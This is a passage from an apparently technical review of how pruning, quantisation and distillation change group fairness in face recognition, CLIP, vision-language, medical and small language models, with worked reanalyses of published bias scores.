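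### What the limit leaves open

The Taylor expansion applies to any change in the weights, whether from pruning or rounding, but the size of the change differs. Suppose a layer's weights follow a bell curve and the largest is four standard deviations from zero. Deleting the smallest 90% produces a change whose norm is about 75% of the original weights' norm. Rounding all the weights with a single step size produces a change of about 16% at 4 bits and 0.9% at 8 bits. Because the Hessian term depends on the square of the change, it would be roughly 20 times smaller for 4-bit rounding than for 90% pruning. The change from 90% pruning is so large that the remainder may no longer be negligible, which weakens the limit in the cases where researchers have reported the most harm.

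Rounding the activations changes the network's outputs without changing any weight, so ‖d‖ does not capture its effect. Das, Romanelli and Fioretto (2024), in *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference*, describe the same problem when engineers replace some of a network's non-linear steps with simpler linear ones. If the weights stayed the same, the limit on the increase in loss would be zero even though the loss had risen. In their UTKFace tests, small groups lost more accuracy than large ones, but the groups were again the classes that the network had to predict. They call the actual relationship between group size and loss of accuracy an open question.

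Even when only the weights change, an upper limit on the increase in a group's loss doesn't determine how much the loss will change or in which direction. In the illustrative example, the limit is 1.50 for group B and 0.30 for group A. But if compression moved the weights directly against B's gradient, in a direction with no curvature, B's loss would fall by 0.25, while A's could rise by the full 0.30. In the two-group proof, the gradients are opposed, so to a first approximation any change that raises one group's loss lowers the other's. The gradient's size alone doesn't determine which group's loss rises. In practice, *You Never Know* (2024) found no consistent direction in the disparities of quantised image-text models.

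A large group can also be close to the decision boundary. CelebA has more women than men, yet 95% pruning raised the total error rate by more percentage points for women than for men.

A small rise in loss can also reduce accuracy more than a large one. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer on a yes/no question falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by 0.41 but the model still answers correctly. If the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the loss rises by only 0.20 but the answer becomes wrong.

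### Doubtful cases after pruning and rounding

The theory's claim about closeness to the decision boundary has held up better than its claim about group size. Iofinova and colleagues examined the CelebA images on which pruned networks most often disagreed with the originals, and found that the original networks had been uncertain about a disproportionate number of them. They counted a prediction as uncertain if its probability lay between 0.1 and 0.9. The share of uncertain predictions was roughly twice as high in networks with 99.5% of their weights removed as in the original networks.

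Across the predicted attributes, the original network's bias also accounted for about 73% of the variation in bias amplification at the highest pruning levels. An auditor can therefore use the original network's bias to look for likely problems before compressing it. The result also means that much of the bias in a heavily pruned network was already present in the original.

For quantisation, the available tests concern objects rather than people. Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, explains why confident answers survive rounding. If rounding changes each of the network's scores by at most η, the winning score can drop by η and a rival can rise by η, so the answer can't change if the lead is more than 2η. With η = 0.8, scores of 5 and 3 become 4.2 and 3.8 at worst, which leaves the answer the same, but scores of 5 and 4 could become 4.2 and 4.8, which changes it.

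Kiselev then rounded the weights of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Storing the weights in 6 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points but changed 5.3% of all answers and 24.5% of those with a narrow lead. The small net loss implies that most of the changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Closeness to the boundary can therefore be used to predict which answers may flip, but not whether the people concerned will be better or worse off.

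In *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling*, Chen, Yeh and Yang (2026) trained networks on deliberately unbalanced classes and found that quantisation lowered accuracy unevenly across them. In a 4-bit network, predictions for a common class were far more confident than those for a rare one, which is consistent with rare cases lying closer to the decision boundary. But the classes were again not demographic groups, and Chen and colleagues note that few studies have examined how low-bit quantisation worsens performance on rare classes.

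### Penalising unequal losses

Tran and colleagues used their theory to design a remedy. Ideally, training would keep the gradient norm and the largest Hessian eigenvalue equal across groups, but computing these at every step makes training more than ten times slower. They therefore substituted a simpler condition, that each group's loss should equal the overall loss. The training procedure minimises

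overall loss + Σ w_a × |loss of group a − overall loss|

and increases the weight w_a for as long as group a's loss differs from the average. Engineers can apply this penalty to the original network, to the pruned one during retraining, or to both. It requires a group label for every training photograph.

In one test, a small network predicted ethnicity, and the researchers compared accuracy across age groups. The gap is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest:

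| Weights removed | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty after pruning | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 17.9 points | 17.2 points |
| 50% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 18.6 points | 16.1 points |
| 70% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 15.2 points | 16.3 points |
| 90% | 55.9% | 47.2% | 13.4 points | 5.0 points |

At 90% pruning, the penalty cut the gap by more than half but lowered overall accuracy by 8.7 points. At the other levels it made little difference, and at 70% the gap was slightly larger with it. Without the penalty, the gap narrowed from 17.9 points at 30% pruning to 13.4 at 90%, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory. Tran and colleagues report better results for larger networks, where the penalty reduced the gaps while accuracy stayed comparable to that of ordinary pruning. In those tests, too, the groups were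 the labels the networks were trained to predict.

Hashemizadeh and colleagues point out that equal accuracy losses from pruning do not necessarily mean equal harm, since the original network may already have treated the groups differently. They re-implemented the penalty, with an addition that makes its estimates for small groups less noisy, and tested it on the ethnicity classifiers with 92.5% of their weights removed. It raised accuracy for "Others" from 69.4% to 82.5% on the training photographs. On new photographs, accuracy for that group rose from 28.5% to 30.9%, which is within the variation between runs. The largest and smallest group losses on these photographs differed by 9.0 points with the penalty and 6.1 without it. None of the methods they tried, including their own constrained form of pruning, reliably reduced the disparity on new photographs.

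Iofinova and colleagues tried a correction that needs no group labels. On average, their original CelebA networks predicted the rarer answer 90% as often as it was true, and the networks with 99.5% of their weights removed predicted it only 81% as often. The researchers used separate validation photographs to reset the probability at which each "no" becomes a "yes", so that the answers occurred about as often as they should. This reduced bias amplification at every pruning level and almost eliminated it in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed. At least on CelebA, then, part of the bias came from a general tendency to give rare answers too seldom, which engineers can correct without retraining the network.

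## Face recognition and image-text models at low precision

Most of the experiments described so far that used data about people deleted weights instead of rounding them. Neto, Caldeira and colleagues (2023), in *Compressed Models Decompress Race Biases*, tested quantised versions of six face-recognition networks on four ethnic groups. When real photographs guided the rounding, accuracy became more uneven across the groups in all six networks, but the ratio between the groups' error rates often fell. In later tests of image-text models, disparities did not consistently rise or fall.

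### Face verification at 32, 8 and 6 bits

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system counts them as a match if the two lists are similar enough. Neto and colleagues used the test set Racial Faces in-the-Wild, which has 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs for each of its four group labels (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

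Four of the networks, from the small MobileFaceNet to the large ResNet-100, were trained on almost six million photographs of 85,000 people, a dataset that was not racially balanced. The quantisation method, QuantFace, uses a set of face images to calibrate a network when converting it from 32 bits to 8 or 6. These images can be real photographs or synthetic faces from an image generator.

With real images, 8-bit quantisation changed the average accuracy of these four networks by less than 0.3 percentage points. The effect of 6-bit quantisation varied widely. ResNet-18 lost 0.9 points and ResNet-100 lost 6.4, which left the larger network less accurate than the smaller one.

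Neto and colleagues measure disparity as the standard deviation of the four groups' accuracies and as the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. Both measures use overall accuracy, which combines false matches with missed ones, so the results don't show whether a compressed network more often matched two different people or failed to match two images of the same person.

### A wider gap and a lower ratio

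The 6-bit version of ResNet-100, calibrated with real images, looks less fair than the original by one measure and fairer by the other. In the table, the accuracies are converted into numbers of mistakes among each group's 6,000 pairs:

| Group | Accuracy, 32 bits | Accuracy, 6 bits | Mistakes, 32 bits | Mistakes, 6 bits | Added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 99.65% | 95.27% | 21 | 284 | 263 |
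| Indian | 98.88% | 93.15% | 67 | 411 | 344 |
| African | 99.00% | 91.70% | 60 | 498 | 438 |
| Asian | 98.50% | 90.32% | 90 | 581 | 491 |

Accuracy was highest for Caucasian faces and lowest for Asian faces before and after quantisation. After quantisation, the error rate rose from 0.35% to 4.73% for Caucasian faces and from 1.50% to 9.68% for Asian faces. The gap between the two groups grew from 1.15 to 4.95 percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates fell from 4.29 to 2.05.

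To see how both can happen, let *a* be the error rate of the best-served group and *b* that of the worst-served group. Compression adds *x* to the first and *y* to the second. Then

the gap grows if y > x

the ratio falls if y/x < b/a

Both conditions hold whenever y/x is between 1 and b/a. Here the error rate rose by 4.38 points for Caucasian faces and 8.18 for Asian faces, so y/x is 1.87, while b/a is 4.29. The increase was larger for Asian faces, but the ratio between the two groups' increases was smaller than the ratio between their original error rates.

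Quantisation made the network worse for every group. The ratio fell because mistakes on Caucasian faces increased more than 13-fold, while those on Asian faces increased about sixfold. The difference is a better measure of the added harm here because it reflects the 491 extra mistakes on Asian pairs, compared with 263 on Caucasian pairs. The original ratio also depends on only 21 mistakes on Caucasian pairs. Ten more would have lowered it to 2.9 with no change for the other groups.

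The two measures sometimes agree. In ResNet-50, 6-bit quantisation with real images increased both the gap, from 1.38 to 3.77 points, and the ratio, from 2.38 to 3.24.

Neither measure is useful for a system that has stopped working, because a network that guessed would have a gap near 0 and a ratio near 1. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* reports a case close to this among uncompressed image-text models tested on Racial Faces in-the-Wild. Ovis1.5 had an error rate of 49%, and its false match rates for the four groups had a ratio of only 1.10. The most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, had an error rate of 29% and a ratio of 4.76.

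### Real and synthetic calibration images

Neto and colleagues conclude that quantisation with synthetic data "mitigates the racial bias of the resulting model". Whether the results support this depends on the model used for comparison. The table gives the standard deviation of the four groups' accuracies in percentage points, where lower means more even:

| Network | Original | 8 bits, real | 8 bits, synthetic | 6 bits, real | 6 bits, synthetic |
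|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 2.41 | 2.68 | 2.38 | 3.36 | 3.02 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 1.23 |
| ResNet-100 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| ResNet-34, balanced training data | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.45 | 2.77 | 1.58 |
| ResNet-34, unbalanced training data | 1.74 | 2.57 | 1.66 | – | – |

Synthetic images gave a lower figure than real ones in 10 of 11 comparisons. The figure was lower than the original network's in only three of the 11, by at most 0.08 points. In those three cases, accuracy fell for every group, except that it rose by 0.02 points (about one pair in 6,000) for Asian faces in the last network. Synthetic images therefore mostly limited the unevenness that quantisation added and did not remove bias from the original network.

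Some of the advantage of synthetic images over real ones also came from lower accuracy. In the 8-bit ResNet-18, accuracy was slightly lower with synthetic images for all four groups, and Caucasian faces had the largest drop. The benefit was more genuine in the 6-bit ResNet-100, where synthetic images raised accuracy for every group, with the largest gain for Asian faces, from 90.32% to 91.92%.

### A balanced calibration set

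One might expect a racially balanced set of calibration images to protect all groups equally. Neto and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on BUPT-Balancedface, which has 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 people, with 7,000 people from each group. They then quantised the network using either the same photographs or the synthetic faces:

| Precision and calibration images | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
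|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32 bits | 96.60% | 94.50% | 94.03% | 93.37% |
| 8 bits, balanced | 94.98% | 93.60% | 92.77% | 90.95% |
| 8 bits, synthetic | 96.03% | 94.40% | 93.97% | 92.50% |
| 6 bits, balanced | 89.22% | 87.87% | 86.25% | 82.80% |
| 6 bits, synthetic | 94.58% | 92.88% | 91.45% | 91.13% |

With balanced images, accuracy fell more for African faces than for any other group at both precisions. At 6 bits, it fell 10.6 points for African faces and 7.4 for Caucasian faces. With synthetic images, the 6-bit loss for African faces was only 2.2 points, even though an ethnicity classifier labelled about 62% of the synthetic faces Caucasian and about 10% African.

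The second ResNet-34 was trained on BUPT-Globalface, which contains two million photographs of 38,000 people in roughly the world's racial proportions. Its accuracy on African faces was 93.87% before quantisation. The 8-bit versions reached 88.75% when calibrated with the training photographs, 89.88% with the balanced set and 93.55% with synthetic faces. Since all three use 8 bits, precision alone cannot explain why the losses ranged from 0.3 to 5.1 points, and the choice of calibration images evidently mattered a great deal.

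The reason the synthetic images worked better is unclear. Neto and colleagues suggest that a quantised network becomes more robust when the images are more varied or when it has not seen them in training. But the image sets also differ in size and origin, and the tables give one result per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. None of the sets includes explicit information about bias, such as the paired stereotypical and anti-stereotypical inputs that *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) uses when quantising language models.

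### Eight CLIP models

CLIP models score how well an image matches a piece of text. They can classify a photograph without further training. The user writes a short description of each possible class, and the model picks the description that best matches the photograph. CLIP models can also search a collection of images for the best matches to a caption.

*You Never Know* compares eight CLIP models with their quantised versions. The models combine three variants of one network design with three training sets of images and captions. The ninth combination was left out because its published weights were corrupted. The researchers applied three widely available methods to each model: 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation from the software company Hugging Face, and an 8-bit method from the PyTorch library that also rounds activations. The two Hugging Face methods largely preserved accuracy, while the PyTorch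 method reduced it. The 4-bit method rounds small blocks of weights separately and spaces its values to suit the typical distribution of weights, which may help explain why it preserved accuracy better than PyTorch's 8-bit method.

The first fairness test used FACET, a set of photographs that labels people by class (52 in all) and by apparent gender, age and skin tone. For each class, the disparity is the difference between two groups in the share of people the model classifies correctly. If a model recognises 80% of lighter-skinned nurses and 70% of darker-skinned ones, the disparity is 0.10. The researchers recorded the highest and lowest disparity across the classes.

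The second test searched FairFace, a set of cropped faces, using 240 favourable and unfavourable captions that have no bearing on a person's race, age or gender. For each group, the measure is

skew = ln(group's share of the top results ÷ its share of the dataset)

A group has a skew of zero when its share of the top results equals its share of the dataset. If a group makes up half the dataset and 60% of the top 1,000 results, its skew is ln(1.2), or 0.18, and the skew of the other half is ln(0.8), or −0.22.

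To look for a general effect, the researchers subtracted each original model's result from that of its quantised version. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the average of the eight changes differed from zero:

t = average change ÷ (standard deviation of the changes ÷ √8)

A large t means the changes mostly have the same sign and similar sizes. If quantisation widened a gap by five points in four models and narrowed it by five in the other four, the average change and t would both be zero, even though the gap changed in every model.

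The two tests produced 66 comparisons across methods, groups and measures. Only three were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The paper does not correct for the number of comparisons and says that its few significant results would probably disappear under most such corrections. It concludes that quantisation had no consistent effect on the size or direction of bias.

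This is good evidence against a general rule for CLIP models, but it doesn't show that quantisation left their biases unchanged. With only eight models, some estimates are very imprecise. For one disparity between middle-aged and younger people under the PyTorch method, the 95% confidence interval for the average change ran from −0.23 to 0.22, so a substantial shift in either direction is possible. The evidence for a small average effect is stronger for Hugging Face's 8-bit method, where 15 of the 16 intervals on FACET lay within 0.06 of zero. A developer planning to use a quantised model still has to test that model, because an average over eight others cannot predict its result.

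These findings do not necessarily contradict those on face recognition. In face recognition, unevenness increased most clearly at 6 bits, often with a substantial loss of accuracy, whereas two of the three methods tested on CLIP caused little loss. The two studies also used different tasks and measures.

### Bias scores of broken models

*You Never Know* notes that a quantised model that answers at random can satisfy many fairness criteria. In *LVLM-Compress-Bench*, Kundu, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in LLaVA, a family of models that give written answers to questions about images. They quantised the models' weights and their cache, which stores intermediate results for words already processed so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

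One of their tests, PAIRS, uses synthetic images that are nearly identical except for the person's race or gender. A typical question is whether someone in hospital scrubs is a doctor or a nurse. An answer scores +1 for the male-dominated occupation, −1 for the female-dominated one and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. The gender bias score is the average for images of men minus the average for images of women.

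Scores for gender and racial bias dropped sharply under the cruder methods of quantising the cache, a drop that Kundu and colleagues attribute largely to incorrect answers. With a 4-bit cache, the simplest method, which uses no separate grids for small groups of values, cut one model's accuracy at reading text in images from 58.19% to 0.12%. Unusable answers score 0, so they lower the bias score even if the model is no fairer. For example, a model that averages +0.5 for men and −0.3 for women has a bias score of 0.8. If nine in ten of its answers then become unusable, the score falls to about 0.08.

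The count of stereotypical words fell for the same reason. When asked for five keywords describing a person, models with a crudely quantised cache often produced no output that could be analysed. A finer method, which uses a separate quantisation grid for each group of 128 values, kept text-reading accuracy at 52.32% even with a 2-bit cache and did not worsen the bias scores on PAIRS.

Medical image classifiers show a similar effect. Woergaard and Selvan (2026), in *FairQuant*, used ordinary quantisation, with no fairness objective, as a baseline for their own method. They rounded only the weights and did not retrain the networks. The table gives three of their six combinations of network and dataset, with accuracy in diagnosing skin conditions and the gap between patient groups:

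| Network and patient groups | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, 8 bits | Accuracy, 4 bits | Gap, original | Gap, 8 bits | Gap, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyViT, skin type | 56.3% | 55.5% | 3.0% | 12.6 points | 12.0 points | 1.9 points |
| DeiT-Tiny, sex | 81.3% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 0.8 points | 0.7 points | 5.7 points |
| ResNet-50, sex | 76.8% | 76.4% | 57.8% | 2.7 points | 1.3 points | 13.9 points |

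At 4 bits, the first network has a much smaller gap only because it fails for nearly everyone. The second network's average accuracy is almost unchanged, but its gap is seven times as large, and accuracy for the worst-served group has fallen from 81.0% to 79.1%. In all six combinations, the worst-served group had lower accuracy at 4 bits than before quantisation, whether the gap widened or narrowed.

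### Image generators

There is less evidence on models that create images from text. *Chameleon* (2026), which presents a way of quantising such models, states that quantisation neither introduces social biases nor removes them. But its experiments measured only image quality and how closely the images followed the prompts, so they do not test that statement.

*T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two distilled models. Stable Diffusion and one of the distilled models, BK-SDM, both produced strongly skewed results when prompted for a magazine cover showing the world's most beautiful person. Distillation therefore does not guarantee balanced images, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because the models differ in other ways.

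In *FairPrune*, Paliwal, Jain and Sharma (2025) pruned Stable Diffusion, using a hand-picked set of images balanced by race and gender to decide which parts to remove. They then generated faces of people in various occupations and labelled them with a classifier. With 5% pruning, the share of faces labelled white fell from 79.5% to 37.6% in version 1.5, closer to the target of 25% for each of four racial groups. But the share labelled male fell from 29.5% to 18.4%, further from the target of 50%. In version 2.0, the white share fell from 80.0% to 27.2%, while the Asian share rose from 7.2% to 56.8%. They did not test the same amount of pruning guided by unbalanced images, so it is unclear whether the balanced images or the pruning itself caused these shifts.

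## Small language and speech models: the results behind the claim that compression reduces bias

The idea that ordinary compression can remove bias comes largely from experiments on small language models. Xu and Hu (2022), in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, reported that distilled copies of GPT-2 wrote less toxic text than the original. Gonçalves and Strubell (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found that quantisation and distillation often moved stereotype scores closer to 50, sometimes more than methods designed to reduce bias did. But most of these improvements came with a loss of language ability, and uncompressed models of similar ability often had scores just as low.

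### Compression compared with debiasing methods

Gonçalves and Strubell tested BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in hidden words, and Pythia, a family of models that write text from left to right. They used dynamic quantisation, rounding the weights of each model's main layers to 8 bits in advance and the activations while the model was running. This method needs no calibration data, and it shrank BERT from 438 to 181 megabytes. For distillation, they used DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, which other developers had already published.

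They compared the results with five debiasing methods. Counterfactual data augmentation trains a model further on text with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. Another method trains the model further with extra dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. INLP and SentenceDebias remove the directions in a model's internal representations that distinguish, for example, men from women. Self-Debias prompts the model to write offensively, records which words become more likely, and gives those words less weight.

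The table averages their CrowS-Pairs results for gender, race and religion. Each figure is the average distance from the ideal score of 50, so lower is better:

| Version | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| 8-bit | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Distilled | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Extra dropout | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Self-Debias | 5.1 | 7.0 |
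| SentenceDebias | 9.6 | 8.8 |

Distillation did best for BERT and quantisation did best for RoBERTa, although neither technique aims to reduce bias.

Gonçalves and Strubell also quantised the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, for a total of four models with three scores each per benchmark. On CrowS-Pairs, ten of the 12 scores moved closer to 50, one stayed the same and one moved away. On StereoSet, all 12 moved closer. The results were similar for Pythia, which they quantised in six sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, at the point in training where each original had its best language-modelling score. Seventeen of the 18 StereoSet scores fell towards 50, and the average change was 2.8 points.

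### Less toxic text from distilled GPT-2

Xu and Hu trained six smaller models to imitate GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. These students had between four and ten layers and learned from about a hundredth of GPT-2's training text. They gave each model sentence openings to continue, then used an automatic classifier to count the toxic results. Some openings came from GPT-2's training text and others from Wikipedia comments, which GPT-2 had not seen. In every test, smaller students produced less toxic text.

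The results on stereotypes were weaker. On WinoBias, a set of 1,584 sentences that tests whether a model links occupations with a gender, smaller distilled models chose the stereotypical pronoun less often. Results on StereoSet did not clearly change. Xu and Hu also pruned GPT-2 but did not test the pruned models for toxicity or bias, so their evidence covers only distillation.

Xu and Hu suggest that compression acts as regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. A large network may memorise prejudiced passages that a smaller one has no room to store. But toxicity also decreased for the Wikipedia openings, and they concede that simple memorisation cannot explain this.

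The students may have been less toxic than GPT-2 partly because their continuations were only about half as long, which gave them fewer chances to include a toxic remark. If each half of a long passage has a 5% chance of containing one, the whole passage has a chance of nearly 10%. But length does not explain the trend among the students, because the smallest one wrote slightly longer passages than the ten-layer one and was still less toxic.

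The students were also worse at predicting text, and the worse a model was at this, the less toxic and biased it appeared. Xu and Hu acknowledge this weakness. To check whether size alone was responsible, they tested three separately trained sizes of the chatbot DialoGPT and found no trend toward less toxicity or bias in the smaller ones. This is evidence against size as the explanation, but the effect could still come from either distillation or the loss of predictive ability that came with it.

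### How much depends on 17 sentence pairs

Almost all of 8-bit BERT's improvement on CrowS-Pairs comes from religion, where the score fell from 62.86 to 46.67. The race score fell by 0.19 and the gender score did not change. The religion percentages match a total of 105 pairs. The original model rated the stereotypical sentence more likely in 66 of them, and the 8-bit version did so in 49. That is a net change of 17 pairs for religion, compared with one of 515 for race and none of 262 for gender.

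With so few pairs, each score is imprecise. If p is the share of stereotypical choices and n the number of pairs, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives 4.7 percentage points for the original and 4.9 for the 8-bit version. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 54 to 72 and from 37 to 56. They overlap, but both models judged the same pairs, so a better test uses the number of flips:

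z = net change ÷ √(number of flips)

Gonçalves and Strubell do not report how many choices flipped, and z depends on that number. If 17 flipped, all away from the stereotype, z is 4.1. If 31 flipped away from it and 14 towards it, z is 2.5. z stays above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, unless more than 75 of the 105 choices flipped, so chance in the selection of pairs probably does not account for the whole change.

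The size of the effect remains very uncertain. With 45 flips, the 95% interval for the fall in the score would run from about 4 to 28 points. Results also varied among the other models. Quantisation shifted the religion score by 13 pairs in the larger BERT but by only two in the larger RoBERTa. In the larger BERT, the race score worsened from 60.39 to 63.11.

### Stereotype scores and language ability

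Unlike CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet also measures how often a model prefers a meaningful option to nonsense. Nadeem and colleagues combine this language-modelling score with the stereotype score to get the idealised context association test (ICAT) score. For BERT and gender, it is 84.17 × (100 − 60.28) ÷ 50, or 66.9. The table shows ICAT scores calculated in the same way from Gonçalves and Strubell's results. The ICAT scores are approximate because the language-modelling score covers all categories, not only gender.

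| Model | Gender stereotype score | Language-modelling score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 | 84.17 | 66.9 |
| 8-bit BERT | 56.99 | 81.23 | 69.9 |
| DistilBERT | 51.55 | 53.87 | 52.2 |
| BERT with INLP | 57.25 | 80.63 | 68.9 |
| RoBERTa | 66.32 | 88.95 | 59.9 |
| 8-bit RoBERTa | 62.40 | 83.20 | 62.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 64.28 | 89.19 | 63.7 |
| RoBERTa with INLP | 60.82 | 88.23 | 69.1 |

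DistilBERT has almost no gender bias by this measure, but it also barely distinguishes meaningful words from nonsense. Choosing at random would score 50 in all three columns. DistilRoBERTa kept its language ability and most of its bias. Its gender score improved by two points, its race score hardly changed, and its religion score rose from 64.28 to 65.44.

If a model replaced some of its answers with random ones, its language-modelling and gender scores would both move towards 50 by the same proportion. DistilBERT's language-modelling score is 89% closer to 50 than BERT's. An equal shift would put its gender score at 51.2, close to the measured 51.55, so random answers could account for the change. For 8-bit BERT, the same calculation gives 59.4, well above the measured 56.99, so random answers alone would not account for the change.

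Random answers therefore do not explain all of the improvement from quantisation. Rounding may still affect the choice between a stereotype and its opposite more than the choice between a sensible answer and a nonsensical one, because the probabilities of a stereotype and its opposite are likely to be closer.

The DistilBERT result also conflicts with a second paper. *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness* (Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues, 2023) reports an overall ICAT of 69.52 for DistilBERT. ICAT can never exceed the language-modelling score, so this is incompatible with a language-modelling score of 53.87. The paper's CrowS-Pairs results for DistilBERT differ too, averaging 11.5 points from 50, slightly worse than BERT. But the two papers' results match exactly for DistilRoBERTa and for the 8-bit versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The cause is unknown,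 though one team may have used a different version of DistilBERT or loaded it incorrectly. Until someone resolves the conflict, the DistilBERT result, which is the best in the comparison with debiasing methods, is unreliable.

Quantisation's effect on ICAT scores depends on the model and category. Gonçalves and Strubell found that the gender ICAT rose in all four quantised models, but RoBERTa's religion ICAT fell from 63.5 to 59.5. Ramesh and colleagues, who combine the categories and use only part of StereoSet, found that quantisation raised BERT's ICAT from 70.30 to 72.06 and lowered RoBERTa's from 67.18 to 65.81.

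### Quantised and original models of equal ability

A rise in ICAT means that, under the ICAT formula, the improvement in stereotype score outweighed the loss of language ability. It does not show that compression removed bias, because a weaker model might have had a lower stereotype score anyway. Gonçalves and Strubell found a strong correlation between language-modelling scores and stereotype scores across the Pythia models, so it is more useful to compare a quantised model with an original model that has about the same language-modelling score.

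Their results for different model sizes and stages of training make this possible. Each group in the table starts with an original model, followed by 8-bit models of similar ability:

| Weights | Precision | Language-modelling score | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | Original | 91.6 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 64.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 8-bit | 91.4 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 8-bit | 91.6 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
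| 6.9 billion | 8-bit | 91.4 | 67.3 | 60.1 | 67.3 |
| 160 million | Original | 90.2 | 61.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| 410 million | 8-bit | 90.5 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| 1.4 billion | 8-bit | 90.1 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| 2.8 billion | 8-bit | 90.5 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| 6.9 billion | 8-bit | 90.5 | 66.6 | 62.2 | 64.7 |

In the first group, six of the nine stereotype scores for 8-bit models are lower than the original's, mostly by about a point. In the second group, all 12 are higher. So quantised models were no less biased overall than originals of equal ability.

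The models in each group differ in size and amount of training as well as precision, so the table cannot isolate the effect of rounding, but it can help developers choose between models. A developer willing to accept a language-modelling score of about 91.5 could use the original 410-million-weight model, which has lower gender and religion scores than the 8-bit model with 6.9 billion weights. The smaller model also needs about 1.6 gigabytes, compared with at least 6.9 for the larger one.

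Gonçalves and Strubell compared each model with its own 8-bit copy at two points in training for each size. The results were similar, and the stereotype scores fell less where the model lost less ability. At the point where the original performed best, quantisation lowered the language-modelling score by an average of 2.2 points and each of the three stereotype scores by an average of 2.4 to 3.0. At the point where the 8-bit copy performed best, the language-modelling score fell by less than one point, the gender and race scores fell by 1.1 and 1.6, and the religion score did not change on average.

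The 8-bit copies were usually at their best after about 20% of the training, and Gonçalves and Strubell suggest that developers who plan to quantise a model could stop training it early. But some of the reduction in bias would come from the shorter training. For the largest Pythia model, the gender score was 69.0 in the best original and 67.3 in the best 8-bit copy. The original scored 67.0 at the same early point, so quantisation did not cause the fall.

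### Distillation under controlled conditions

Published student models such as DistilBERT differ from their teachers in several ways, and Xu and Hu trained only one student of each kind. In response, Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) designed a more controlled experiment, reported in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*. They trained BERT three times, from different random starting points, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then distilled each of these teachers into students with one to 12 layers.

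One of their tests measures whether a model draws conclusions from gender stereotypes. Given "The plumber bought a boat", for instance, a model should not conclude that "The man bought a boat" is true or that "The woman bought a boat" is false. The test contains almost two million such pairs. The researchers also used SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, which examines the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent sentences. It first calculates an association for each sentence about a group:

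association = average similarity to sentences about A − average similarity to sentences about B

A and B might be careers and family. The effect size compares the associations of two groups, such as men and women:

effect size = (average association of group 1 − average association of group 2) ÷ standard deviation of all the associations

An effect size of zero means that the model associates both groups with A and B to the same degree.

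Students with six to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers. A 12-layer student is as large as its teacher, so losing layers cannot explain its extra bias. On most tests, bias peaked in students with four layers. Smaller students were mostly less biased than these, but their accuracy also dropped sharply. This matches the pattern in DistilBERT, which had a low stereotype score but also a severe loss of ability.

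The scores varied widely, even between teachers that differed only in their random starting point. Most of the earlier work compared one teacher with one student, and such a comparison could show an apparent rise or fall in bias by chance.

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, repeated DistilBERT's training with different numbers of layers, using 30% of its original text. Students with fewer layers tended to have a higher average gender effect size on SEAT, with a correlation of −0.82. When the researchers removed the part of the training penalty that makes the student reproduce the teacher's probabilities, the average effect size fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and performance on a set of language tasks fell from 76.7 to 75.2. In this experiment, imitating the teacher increased gender bias, the opposite of what the regularisation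 hypothesis predicts.

Gonçalves and Strubell also used SEAT, but their tables contain apparent copying errors. After quantisation, the larger BERT and the smaller RoBERTa have identical results on all seven race tests, and the two sizes of BERT have identical results on all four religion tests. These results cannot show whether compression reduces or increases bias.

### Toxicity filters and dialects

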